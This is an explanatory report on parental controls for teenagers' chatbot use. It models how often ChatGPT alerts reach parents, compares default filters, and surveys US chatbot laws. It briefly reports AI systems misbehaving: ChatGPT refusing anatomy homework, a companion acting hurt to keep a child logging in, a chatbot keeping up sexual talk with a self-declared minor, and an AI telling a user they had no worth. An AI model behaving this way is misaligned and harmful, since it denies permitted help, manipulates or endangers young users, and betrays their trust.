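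Attentiveness seems to mean how well teenagers thought they tracked and moderated their own use, which is different from how many hours they spent, what they saw or whether they came to harm. A boy whose mother locks his phone at ten o'clock may spend less time on Instagram without getting any better at noticing when he has had enough. MYST gives a reason to doubt that supervision teaches self-control, but the quoted findings don't show that limits fail to reduce use.

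Meta's lawyers said in court that the study was about whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not about clinical addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he recognised the study's name but remembered nothing specific, although documents suggested he had approved it. He confirmed that Meta had given parents and teenagers no warning based on the findings.

A month earlier, Meta had complained in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers were citing its internal documents selectively. Meta could settle whether that happened with MYST by publishing the whole study, including the questions. The court found Meta and Google liable and awarded Kaley $6 million (Fortune, 2026), but the verdict concerned harm caused by the platforms and doesn't show whether MYST's findings about parents were correct.

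MYST conflicts less with the academic research than the headlines suggest, because "little association" could describe the findings of both. The older meta-analyses found a correlation of about 0.06, and if that were the true size, a survey of 1,000 families would detect it only about half the time.

A Gallup analysis of American teenagers looks more encouraging for parents. Teenagers who were supervised by their parents and close to them were less likely to use social media heavily. Gallup measured how much teenagers used social media, while MYST measured how attentive they rated themselves, so both results could be right. But it is hard to say how much of Gallup's result comes from supervision. Teenagers who get on well with their parents may spend less time online because they enjoy being with their family.

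### When trouble comes before the rules

Parents often make rules because a child already has a problem, so a helpful rule can look as if it caused the problem. Researchers call this reverse causation.

In a hypothetical group of 200 teenagers, 40 have started talking to a chatbot late into the night. Parents set quiet hours for 30 of those 40 and, as a precaution, for 40 of the other 160. The quiet hours solve the problem for ten of the 30, and nobody else's chatbot use changes.

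A researcher then surveys all 200 families. Of the 70 teenagers with quiet hours, 20 (29%) still have the problem. Of the 130 without, ten (8%) have it. The problem is more than three times as common among the teenagers with quiet hours, even though quiet hours helped ten of them and made none worse.

The bias can also run the other way and make rules look more effective than they are. Wang found that teenagers with hands-off parents were the keenest on taking risks, and suggests that some may have resisted supervision until their parents gave up. If so, the teenagers who still had rules would be the ones who were easier to supervise.

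Following the same families over time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Latvian parents may have installed controls because they noticed early signs of compulsive use that the first survey didn't detect. Wang had three years of data but compared the teenagers' well-being only in the first year, so the study can't show whether a change in parenting came before a change in well-being.

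Experiments deal with this by assigning families to groups at random. A review of programmes that teach parents about digital safety found five such trials that measured children's screen time. On average, the programmes reduced it by about half of the typical spread between children, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to large, and results varied a good deal between trials. So parents can probably learn to reduce screen time, but these trials don't show that the children came to less harm.

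### From social media to chatbots

No published study seems to have compared harm among young chatbot users with and without parental oversight. The tests of ChatGPT's controls used adults posing as teenagers, and the surveys of parents cover what parents do or know but don't track what happens to their children. We therefore have to judge which findings from older media are likely to apply to chatbots.

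The findings on time limits probably carry over to chatbots best. Quiet hours stop a teenager from using ChatGPT at midnight much as a limit on Instagram does, and they have the same weakness, since the teenager can open something else.

The findings on risk are harder to apply to chatbots. Much of the risk on social media comes from other people, such as bullies and strangers who ask for photographs, and parents can tell a child in advance what a suspicious stranger might say. A child has less reason to suspect bad advice from a chatbot that is patient, polite and usually helpful. Chen and Shi found that the effects of restriction and discussion differed by medium and by type of risk, so their averages may not apply to chatbots.

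A child will probably type different things to a chatbot when a parent is present, whereas a film is the same whether the child watches it alone or with a parent. Shared chatbot use is therefore a poor substitute for supervision, though it can still teach a child to check the answers.

Supervision may intrude more on a child's privacy with chatbots than with social media. Her Instagram posts are what she has chosen to show other people, but her ChatGPT history may be closer to a diary and contain questions she has asked nobody else.

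A proper trial would have to be large. If 5% of teenagers had a harmful experience with a chatbot within six months, and parental oversight reduced this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on what counts as a harmful experience and measure it in a way that doesn't depend on the parent noticing. Otherwise the supervised group might appear to suffer more harm only because their parents noticed more of it.

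### How much to see

Parents who supervise have to choose how much of their child's conversations to see. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents 12 simulated exchanges and asked what worried them and how they would change the answers. The parents worried about exchanges that existing controls don't address. They wanted to see and adjust individual conversations, with controls that suited their child's age and their own way of supervising.

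Parents understandably want this, but the study probably overstates how much they would use it. A parent who has just read 12 selected exchanges, many of them worrying, will want to see any like them. At home, such exchanges would be scattered among hundreds of messages about homework and football, and the parent would have to keep looking for years. The interviews also couldn't show how a child would behave after learning that a parent was reading.

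Parents who read more of their children's chats may still miss what matters, because they tend to react to single events while experts look for patterns. Yu, Mohi and colleagues found this difference in a study where parents also favoured safeguards with broader oversight, while the experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis.

Suppose Leila uses one chatbot for a month. She asks about homework on most days. She writes "one more worksheet and I'll die", and she asks how to help a friend who has stopped eating lunch. On 11 nights she asks whether her other friends secretly dislike her, wording the question slightly differently each time. The table shows what her mother would learn from different kinds of supervision.

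| What her mother can see | What she would probably learn | What she could miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | Nothing, if the system works as intended | The 11 nights |
| Broad topics from the past seven days | That Leila has asked about relationships and health | Whose health it is, and that the questions about friends have gone on for weeks |
| Messages containing alarming words | The worksheet joke, and perhaps the friend's eating | The 11 nights, if Leila never uses an alarming word |
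| Every message | All of it, if she has time to read it | How serious the joke is, and which messages matter |

The 11 nights are the best reason here to talk with Leila. An expert would be more likely to ask about them than about the worksheet joke, which a parent who judges by single events would raise first.

Current controls are poorly suited to finding such a pattern. OpenAI sends alerts only for serious concerns, and Meta shows only a week of topics at a time. Leila's mother would have to keep her own notes to see that "Relationships" had come up every week since September.

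A service could instead tell parents about a change over time without showing any messages, such as that a teenager has had many more conversations about distress this month than last. Leila's mother would then know to ask how things were going, without having to read about the friend. Such a summary would need testing first, because it could mistake a school project on depression for the teenager's own distress. Some teenagers would object even to this.

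### What watching costs

The most obvious drawback of monitoring is the child's loss of privacy. Some of what a parent reads will also be about other people, such as Leila's friend, who never agreed to let Leila's mother know about her eating. A monitoring app from an outside company may also pass the child's messages to another business, so parents should check for this before installing one.

Damage to trust matters for safety as well, because parents depend on children to tell them things. Liu, Chen and Brown (2020) pooled 32 studies of how parents learn about the activities and relationships of children aged 10 to 18. What children chose to tell their parents was a better source of knowledge than anything parents did, except being warm. Warmth and reasonable rules seemed to make children's openness more likely to inform their parents. Psychological control, such as making a child feel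 guilty, was the poorest source of knowledge.

These studies are about adolescents' lives in general, and reverse causation is a concern here too, since it is easier to be warm towards a teenager who talks. Still, they suggest how close monitoring could fail. If Leila finds out that her mother has been secretly reading her chats, she may delete them, move to another chatbot and stop telling her mother about her day, leaving her mother knowing less than before she started reading. In the review of control tools, both parents and children worried about conflict and lost trust.

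Monitoring could also discourage a teenager from asking for help. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt bad had told nobody about it. If one of them stopped asking because a parent might read the question, they might keep the problem to themselves rather than talk to a person. Researchers don't appear to have measured how often this happens with chatbots, so the risk is plausible but not established.

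Parents may still have good reason to read a child's messages. A nine-year-old needs less privacy from parents than a 16-year-old and is less able to judge a bad answer. If a teenager may be about to hurt themselves, most parents would accept a loss of trust to find out what is happening. The case for reading everything is weakest for an older teenager who is sleeping, eating and seeing friends as usual, because the parent is unlikely to find much and could lose much of the teenager's trust.

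For most families with a teenager, it seems best to start with a few limits and regular conversation, and to reserve parents' full access to the chats for emergencies. Parents should also say in advance what they can see and when they would look further. Leila's mother might tell her that she looks at the chat topics on Sundays and will ask to read the chats only if an alert arrives or she has a serious reason to think Leila is in danger. Leila may not like this, but she won't have to wonder whether her mother is reading everything.

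There is little evidence yet on whether agreed limits work better than imposed ones. The review of control tools cites one study in which settings worked better when families chose them together, but it involved only ten children, aged two to six. Stanford's *Youth Well-being Project* describes much larger ongoing experiments, run with the parental control software company Qustodio, involving about 1,000 parents and their 9- to 14-year-old children. Some parents will set smartphone limits alone and others will set them with their child, and the researchers plan to compare the effects on the children's well-being, social lives and schoolwork.

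## Working out how many children the whole arrangement protects

When a teenager has a dangerous conversation with a chatbot, several steps have to work before a parent hears about it in time. The parent can easily hear nothing even if each step is fairly reliable, because the chances multiply. If five steps each work nine times out of ten, all five work only 59% of the time, and that falls to 33% if each works eight times out of ten.

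### Five steps to a warning

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical teenagers through the five steps. All of them use ChatGPT, and each has one dangerous conversation with a chatbot. All five values are assumptions, and each applies only to the teenagers for whom the earlier steps worked. For example, 0.7 is the chance that a teenager with a linked account has the conversation on that account rather than somewhere else.

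| Step | Assumed probability | Teenagers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT treats the teenager as a minor (a) | 0.8 | 800 |
| A parent has linked accounts with the teenager (l) | 0.10 | 80 |
| The conversation happens on that account (s) | 0.7 | 56 |
| OpenAI sends an alert (d) | 0.5 | 28 |
| The parent sees the alert and can act in time (r) | 0.8 | 22 |

The share of teenagers whose parents get a timely warning is a × l × s × d × r = 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.022, or about 2 in 100.

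Most of the loss happens at linking, where 720 of the 1,000 teenagers drop out. If 47% of families linked accounts instead of 10%, about 11 in 100 would get a warning. If linking stayed at 10% and OpenAI sent an alert about every dangerous conversation, the figure would be about 4 in 100. Improving the later steps could not raise it above 8 in 100, because only 80 of the 1,000 have a linked account that OpenAI treats as a minor's.

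### How much evidence is behind each value

The value for age, 0.8, falls between two rough figures. According to a secondhand report, OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which would make the value 0.88. It would be 0.67 if the third of British children who have ever given a false age online had all posed as adults on ChatGPT and the system had caught none of them.

The 10% for linking is the upper limit of the leaked figure for Instagram supervision in 2022, so it may well be too high. At Snapchat's rate of about 0.7%, fewer than 2 parents in 1,000 would get a timely warning. The 47% is the share of parents who use screen-time controls on smartphones, according to a survey cited by the California State Assembly. Those controls don't send alerts about conversations, so the estimate that 11 in 100 parents would get a timely warning assumes that linking becomes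 as common as phone limits.

Teenagers' use of several chatbots limits how high s can be. Volvoikar (2025), in the technology site Techlicious, reports Pew's figures for each product: 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Microsoft Copilot, 9% Character.AI and 3% Claude. Since 64% used any chatbot, the average user had used about two of these six. The value of s is 0.5 for a teenager who is equally likely to confide in ChatGPT or one other chatbot, and 1 for a teenager who uses only ChatGPT, always from the linked account. The 0.7 is a guess between the two.

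The 0.5 for alerts is also a guess, because neither the Youth AI Safety Institute nor Ersoz and colleagues gave an overall detection rate for their tests.

The right value of d also depends on what a parent considers dangerous. If OpenAI's conditions for an alert cover half of the conversations a parent would want to know about, and its system detects half of those, d is 0.25 and the final figure falls to about 1 in 100.

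There seems to be no research on how often parents see an alert in time, so r is a guess too. OpenAI's one-hour target is fast enough for a worry about dieting, but may be far too slow for a teenager in immediate danger. Ersoz and colleagues point out that an alert may be missing because it wasn't delivered properly or because emails were batched, so a parent could hear nothing even if OpenAI's system worked.

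OpenAI could replace most of these guesses with real figures. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one. The answers would supply a, l and d, and part of s and r.

Until then, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000, using pessimistic values at every step (0.67 × 0.007 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5), to about 30 in 100, using optimistic ones (0.88 × 0.47 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The 2 in 100 therefore doesn't measure how many children the alerts protect. The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements and for comparing alerts with a safeguard that needs fewer steps.

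### A filter that needs no link

ChatGPT's stricter content setting is on by default for every user OpenAI treats as a minor, so no parent has to link an account or read a message. If this filter blocks 80% of the harmful answers it screens, it blocks 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.45 of those across all the teenagers' conversations, or 45 in 100, which is 20 times the figure for alerts.

The values for age and account (a and s) appear in both calculations, so they cancel out in the comparison. The filter does better whenever the share of harmful answers it blocks is greater than l × d × r, which is 0.04 with the original values. A filter that blocked only one harmful answer in 20 would exceed that threshold. Even with the optimistic values, the threshold is only 0.38.

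For ChatGPT, 80% looks like a cautious assumption, since OpenAI's August model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on the company's deliberately difficult under-18 tests. It may be too high for other products. The California State Assembly cites a test of Meta's safety tools for teenagers' accounts, which found that 64% of them were ineffective and 17% worked as described. These figures measure the share of tools that work rather than the share of harmful content blocked, but they are a reason not to assume that a protection works because it is on by default.

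The 45 in 100 is also too high an estimate of what the teen filter adds, because ordinary ChatGPT refuses many harmful requests from users of any age. If ordinary ChatGPT would have blocked 60% of the harmful answers anyway, the teen filter adds only 20 percentage points, which comes to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.11, or 11 in 100.

Repeated requests reduce the protection further. If a child makes five requests that could each bring a harmful answer, and the filter blocks each one 80% of the time, the chance that it blocks all five is only 33% (0.8⁵). The filter would then keep about 18 in 100 such conversations free of harmful answers, and about 6 in 100 if the child made ten requests. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so the loss will be smaller if the filter recognises the subject and refuses every version of the question.

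Being 20 times as common as the alert doesn't make the filter 20 times as valuable, because the two protect children in different ways. A filter can stop ChatGPT from recommending a dangerous diet, but nobody at home learns that the girl asking has stopped eating. If ChatGPT suggests a hotline or a doctor, she still has to make contact herself. One alert that gets a suicidal teenager to a doctor could matter more than thousands of blocked answers.

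### Families are not all alike

Multiplying the five values is correct only if each one describes the teenagers who got through the earlier steps. Most available figures describe teenagers in general, so the result can be too high or too low.

The age step may count the same loss twice. OpenAI ends a link when it classifies the account holder as an adult. If 10% of all teenagers have a working link, OpenAI already treats everyone in that 10% as a minor, and we shouldn't multiply by 0.8 again. Leaving out the 0.8 raises the result from 2 in 100 to about 3.

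Parents who link accounts are probably also more attentive than average. In a hypothetical case, 200 of the 1,000 teenagers have especially attentive parents. The values of a and d stay at 0.8 and 0.5 for everyone, but the groups otherwise differ as follows.

| | 200 teenagers with attentive parents | The other 800 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts linked | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Conversation on the linked account | 90% | 65% | 70% |
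| Parent sees the alert and can act in time | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Parents warned in time | 29 | 4 | 33 |

The averages are the same as before, but the number of parents warned rises from 22 to 33. Nearly all of them are in the attentive group, where parents were most likely to notice a problem without an alert. The California State Assembly similarly found that better-resourced parents are better placed to use the most effective strategies.

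But the parents who link may be strict rather than attentive. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) summarises earlier research finding that strict parents were the most likely to use control apps and that teenagers under more parental control ran into more risks online. The apps may reinforce bad parenting habits, an explanation the paper mentions. Parents may also have installed them after something had gone wrong. In that case, linked families would have a disproportionate number of dangerous conversations, and alerts would reach a larger share of them than the original calculation suggests.

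Parents can also find out from their children. In McBain and colleagues' survey, the rate of telling a trusted adult was 16 in 100. If parents heard about dangerous conversations at that rate, adding the alerts would bring the total who found out to about 18 in 100. Persuading five more teenagers in every 100 to tell a parent would inform more parents than making OpenAI's detection perfect at the current assumed rate of account linking, though it might be much harder.

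The calculation treats every alert that a parent reads in time as a success, which is wrong for some children. The institute's testers played teenagers including Amara, a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. One test message warned that he would turn violent if ChatGPT contacted him. In a real case like this, all five steps could work and still leave the child in more danger.

### What to improve first

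With the original values, a regulator who wants more parents to get warnings should start with linking. The table shows the effect of improving one step at a time, compared with 22 warnings per 1,000 teenagers if nothing changes.

| Step improved | Warnings per 1,000 if it improves by 10 percentage points | Warnings per 1,000 if it always works |
|---|---|---|
| Age (a) | 25 | 28 |
| Linking (l) | 45 | 224 |
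| Account used (s) | 26 | 32 |
| Alert sent (d) | 27 | 45 |
| Parent acts in time (r) | 25 | 28 |

Other values can give the same total but call for a different priority. If 47% of families linked accounts but OpenAI sent alerts about only 10% of dangerous conversations, the result would again be about 2 in 100. Linking every family would then raise it to only about 4 in 100, while sending alerts about 50% of dangerous conversations would raise it to 11. A regulator therefore needs the figure for each step as well as the number of alerts sent.

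The institute recommends that OpenAI either extend some form of notification to teenagers without a linked parent or make linking a condition of using ChatGPT. If every teenager complied, compulsory linking would raise the number of cases in which parents get a warning from 2 in 100 to 22. But some teenagers would probably sign up as adults to avoid it. If that cut a from 0.8 to 0.5, parents would get a warning in 14 cases out of 100, and the filter's figure would fall from 45 to 28.

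If the aim is to block harmful answers, linking doesn't matter and a regulator should look at age recognition first. Raising the recognition rate, a, from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the number of children the filter protects from 45 to 50 in 100, but it could inconvenience many adults by mistaking them for minors. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Common Sense Media, and an earlier report put the number of minors at about 100 million. With those numbers, each additional percentage point of minors recognised would add about a million children, and each percentage point of adults misjudged would affect about nine million people. OpenAI emails users whom it moves to the teen version, so adults who are willing to verify their age can correct a mistake quickly.

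A household can replace some of the probabilities with facts. Nora's mother knows that the accounts are linked and can check that ChatGPT treats Nora as a minor, so a and l are both 1. The mother's chance of a timely warning is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28 in 100. The table compares Nora's family with others under the same assumptions, except where it gives a different value.

| Situation at home | Chance of a timely warning | What to do first |
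|---|---|---|
| The account shows "18 or older" | None | Correct the age, which also turns on the teen filter |
| Correct age, no link (Tom) | None | Link the accounts, which raises it to 28 in 100 |
| Correct age and linked (Nora) | 28 in 100 | Ask which other chatbots she uses; if she confided only in the linked account, it would be 40 |
| Linked, but the teenager mostly confides in another chatbot (s = 0.2) | 8 in 100 | Find out which one, and what protections it has |
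| Linked, but OpenAI's alerts rarely work (d = 0.1) | 6 in 100 | Talk more often, because no change at home can raise it above 10 |

Nora's mother could also make sure that an alert from OpenAI wakes her at night. At best, that would raise her chance of a timely warning from 28 to 35 in 100.

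## Deciding what to leave to parents and what to require of others

Nora's mother can link accounts, set quiet hours and keep her phone beside the bed, but only companies, schools and legislators can make OpenAI's alerts more reliable, find out how often they fail, or decide which chatbots the school lets pupils use. Some people in the American debate want to give parents better tools and leave most decisions to them. Others want chatbots to be safe even for a child whose parents do nothing, or want companies to keep teenagers out until the products improve.

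### The case for parents first

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues for parental choice because children of the same age differ in maturity and parents usually know their own child better than a legislator or a company does. A feature that harms one child may help another. For example, an educational companion might celebrate an A on a test, while another companion acts hurt when a child fails to log in. Colorado has banned points and rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, but ITIF would rather require controls that let parents decide.

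ITIF also objects that bans burden adults, because a company has to check every user's age to exclude minors. Adults may therefore have to hand over a selfie or an identity document to use the service. ITIF adds that bans and compulsory time limits could violate the First Amendment because they restrict access to speech.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications, and it would create family accounts for overseeing children under 13. ITIF likes the emphasis on parents but criticises other parts of the bill, including the collection of children's chat logs. It warns that some children have parents who "do not have their best interests in mind" and that older teenagers need some privacy.

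Few parents use the controls they already have, which weakens this position. A law requiring better controls would help Leila's mother but not Tom. Some parents are also less able to supervise than others, which is another reason not to rely on them. ITIF proposes making the controls easier to find and understand. This might work but is largely untested.

### The case for safe defaults

Supporters of default protection also accept that families differ, but they want the strictest settings to apply until a parent loosens them. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology policy for the state's legislature, recommends this in *AI Chatbots* (2026). By default, the company would not train its models on a minor's chats, keep data from one chat to the next or allow romantic or sexual conversation. A parent could relax some of these limits, for example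 by turning on memory for a child who uses the chatbot as an algebra tutor. This leaves parents much of the choice ITIF wants for them, and a child whose parents never open the settings keeps the full protection.

The California State Assembly paper supports the same side, calling existing tools "underused, difficult to navigate, often ineffective, and siloed across dozens of platforms". California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, sets requirements for operators that don't depend on parents doing anything. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human, remind the user to take a break every three hours and block sexually explicit material.

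But SB 243 covers fewer children than it first appears to. A child who gives a false age may not count as a "known minor". According to JCOTS, the legislature also exempted smart speakers and video games at the request of industry representatives, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. Ben, the 12-year-old whose mother has blocked ChatGPT on his phone, could still encounter a chatbot through the kitchen speaker or Roblox. The privacy campaign group EPIC notes in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which had more substantial limits.

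Critics of strict defaults worry that companies will block too much. ITIF argues that if a company can be sued for failing to prevent a vaguely defined harm, its safest course is to restrict anything about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality, including answers that would help. ChatGPT's refusals of anatomy homework suggest that the risk is real. JCOTS concedes that there is little evidence yet of particular design features causing harm across the population. It argues for acting anyway, because the worst cases are so severe and because companies haven't shown enough commitment to proving their products safe. That argument supports crisis protocols better than it supports restricting chatbots from saying "I" by default, which JCOTS also proposes.

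The two organisations disagree about which chatbots the rules should cover. ITIF wants the law to distinguish clearly between companions and general assistants, so that rules about emotional attachment don't also apply to a shop's customer service chatbot. JCOTS thinks this distinction is meaningless for policy because people confide in both. It would exempt chatbots with demonstrated safeguards, and those designed to limit attachment, such as by ending continuous use after three hours or not remembering earlier chats. JCOTS is more convincing, since Adam Raine's parents thought he was using a study tool, and the JCOTS exemptions would still cover most shops' chatbots.

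### The case for no access until the product is safe

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to pause marketing ChatGPT for Teens and keep teenagers off ChatGPT "until it can offer a safe, developmentally appropriate experience". The call has no legal force. Common Sense Media argues that OpenAI should have to show that the product is safe before children use it, and the institute's tests had found faults that most parents wouldn't know about.

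Most bills to exclude minors are narrower because they cover only companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar under-18s from AI companions and require age verification for companion accounts. New York legislators passed S 9051 in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), it would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The headline is premature because the bill still needs the governor's signature.

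Whether exclusion reduces harm depends on where the excluded teenagers go. Suppose, as before, that ChatGPT recognises 800 of 1,000 teenagers as minors, that the teen version blocks 80% of harmful answers and that the ordinary version blocks 60%. If each teenager makes one dangerous request, 160 of the 800 and 80 of the other 200 get a harmful answer, or 240 in total. Now suppose a ban removes the 800, but half of them return with an adult's birthday or switch to a chatbot only as safe as ordinary ChatGPT. Then 160 of those 400 and 80 of the 200 who were never recognised get a harmful answer, so the total is still 240.

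On these assumptions, a ban reduces harmful answers only if fewer than half of the teenagers get around it. That threshold would be higher if the teen version works less well than assumed, and lower if the teenagers move to companions with weaker safeguards. Nobody knows what the real share would be. Blake and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that young people still use Character.AI after its restriction on minors, and note that they can get in by giving a false age. The calculation leaves out any benefits the excluded teenagers would lose.

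### The case for supervised access

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) compares keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood with keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It argues that these teenagers would reach 18 less prepared to use a technology that will shape their working lives. According to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a single week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. To address the risks, OpenAI combines default safeguards with controls that parents can add.

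This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against Common Sense Media's demand, which would end when the product was safe. The nine-in-ten figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because "information" is a broad category and a teenager who asks for help with fractions once and confides in ChatGPT every night counts as a learner. OpenAI mentions "promising gains" from early evaluations of study mode but gives no numbers with the claim. It also has a commercial interest in keeping teenage users.

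Teenagers could learn with AI without having access to everything ChatGPT offers. For example, a school could provide a tutor that explains algebra and doesn't remember personal conversations. This would address much of both OpenAI's case for learning and the other side's case for caution, although some teenagers would still go elsewhere for company.

### What teenagers say about restrictions

Adults make most of these arguments. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect the writers, so the wording isn't the writers' own.

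Some of the writers accepted age limits in principle but thought the companies had drawn them badly. One said many teenagers use these apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times, not mainly for sexual content. Another recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. A third had used an app to manage their mental health but lost access to it because they were a minor. A fourth stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers or being identified.

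Their objections are mostly to sudden, total restrictions. A company could respond by blocking sexual roleplay first, giving notice before it closes a service, and helping users find a person to talk to. These steps would matter most to teenagers who have come to depend on a companion chatbot. One writer described having a panic attack on finding the site unavailable, which is a reason to restrict such products, but gradually.

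The posts don't show whether the support outweighs the harm. The researchers were studying overreliance, and they told the model to prioritise dependence and distress when selecting quotations. They also can't be sure that any particular writer was a teenager. Some accounts support restrictions, including one in which a user told a chatbot that they were underage and it continued to use sexual language.

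Berkane and colleagues found a similar mixture of benefit and harm. One teenager realised through a chatbot that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. Another described an AI that told someone using it as a therapist that they had no worth. Legislators who hear only about the second case will write a different law from those who hear about both, so JCOTS's recommendation to ask young people about draft bills is sensible.

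### Who would have to act

The measures on offer differ in whether they need a parent and in how easily an outsider can check them.

| Measure | Who has to act | Does it work without a parent? | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default teen mode | The chatbot company | Yes, if the company recognises the child as a minor | Testers pose as teenagers, and a regulator asks for error rates |
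| Age signal from a device or app store | The maker of the device's software or the store, and every app that receives the signal | Only if someone has entered the child's true age | Testers set up a child's device and see which apps respond |
| Mandatory parental tools | The company builds them and a parent uses them | No | Anyone can see whether the tool exists, but only the company knows how many use it |
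| Incident protocol | The company | Yes for a crisis referral, no for an alert to a parent | Test conversations, and reports of real incidents |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor, with access the company must grant | Yes | A regulator approves the auditor and reviews the methods |
| Published adoption and alert data | The company | Yes, but it protects children only indirectly | An auditor compares the figures with the company's records |
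| Duties on schools | The school or district | Yes, on school accounts | Parents ask for the list of approved tools, and inspectors test the logins |

A crisis protocol doesn't depend on accurate ages if it covers every user. JCOTS recommends covering everyone because chatbots have harmed adults too. A teenager who signed up as a 25-year-old would then get the same referral as one who gave their real age. Applying the teen version's limits on romance or violence in fiction to every adult would be much harder to justify.

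**Age signals.** ITIF wants Congress to require the makers of operating systems to offer a "child flag". A parent could switch it on when setting up a phone, or later, and the phone would signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for flagged users. Adults would not have to prove their age. Parents would enter a child's age once per device instead of once per app, which is a big improvement because a typical teenager's phone has 40 apps.

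The flag is still opt-in, though. If 47% of parents set it, the same share as use screen-time controls on smartphones, and ChatGPT relied on it alone, the teen filter would protect 26 children in 100 instead of the 45 estimated earlier. If ChatGPT used both the flag and age prediction, and prediction still caught 80% of the children without a flag, the filter would protect 50 in 100. The real gain would probably be smaller, because parents who set a flag are also more likely to have made sure the child gave a true age. A flag is therefore worth adding to age prediction but would be a poor replacement for it.

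California has gone further than an optional flag. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a group of child-safety bills that included age verification, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). The signed version of one bill, AB 1043, requires operating systems to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age range to apps, starting in January 2027. It doesn't require anyone to check the answer, so the age range will be reliable only if the person setting up the device answers honestly.

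**Reports and audits.** Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) argues for transparency by pointing to social media. Companies shared little of their data, so researchers had to collect their own data slowly and indirectly. Voluntary promises did little to reduce harm, and legislators who waited for conclusive science found that the platforms had already taken over the market. To avoid repeating this with chatbots, JCOTS proposes that companies file risk assessments with the state's behavioural health department, report crisis referrals and bad responses to crises, and submit a yearly account of users' complaints. After a year, JCOTS would review whether the reports had been useful.

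SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another 5,000, the first may be more careful, or it may have more users, or it may show a hotline to anyone who mentions feeling sad. Reports would be more useful if they also included how many conversations called for a referral and how many of those got one.

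Neither SB 243's annual count nor the examples in JCOTS's proposal include the figures a parent most needs, such as how many teenage accounts have a linked parent and how often alerts fail. A company can publish the number of linked accounts from its own database, but measuring how often alerts fail requires an outside audit of real conversations. Even with names removed, such an audit would intrude on teenagers' privacy, because a stranger would read what they thought was private. JCOTS admits that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out such a law.

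The provisions JCOTS finds in most state chatbot laws put duties on chatbot operators, not on schools. ITIF wants schools to teach children, before they are 15 or 16, to judge sources and recognise unhealthy attachment, with parental controls filling the gap until then. The AWARE Act, part of a larger bill that has passed the House, would have the Federal Trade Commission publish educational materials on chatbots.

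Lessons won't tell Ben's mother which chatbots he can use through his school login. Each school could have a modest duty to publish the chatbots that pupils can reach on its accounts, say who looks at the conversations, and name a person who will contact parents about a serious concern. Most schools presumably have some of this information already, but they would have to train the named person, since few teachers have learned what to do when a pupil's AI use seems harmful.

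### What is law and what is not

The most important laws in force so far are state laws. JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, up from the 11 that Eichen and Leong counted in June in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. But several haven't taken effect. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists an effective date of 1 January 2026 for SB 243 and 1 July 2027 for the Idaho and Nebraska laws. EPIC also gives 1 July 2027 for SB 243, apparently because the annual reports start then.

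| Measure | Latest step | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis protocol, and extra limits for known minors |
| New York's 2025 chatbot law | Enacted in 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts |
| New York A 10008-C | Enacted in 2026 | Bars companions for minors on social media |
| Idaho S 1297, Nebraska LB 525 | Enacted; take effect in July 2027 | Safety and transparency duties, including crisis referrals |
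| New York S 9051 | Passed the legislature in June 2026 | Bars companion chatbots for minors |
| Virginia HB 635 and SB 796 | Carried over to the 2027 session | Crisis safeguards and limits on emotional dependence |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed the House in June 2026 | Parental controls, strict privacy defaults, break reminders and crisis resources |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Cleared a Senate committee in April 2026 | Bars minors from AI companions |
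| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Introduced in April 2026 | Family accounts and parental settings |

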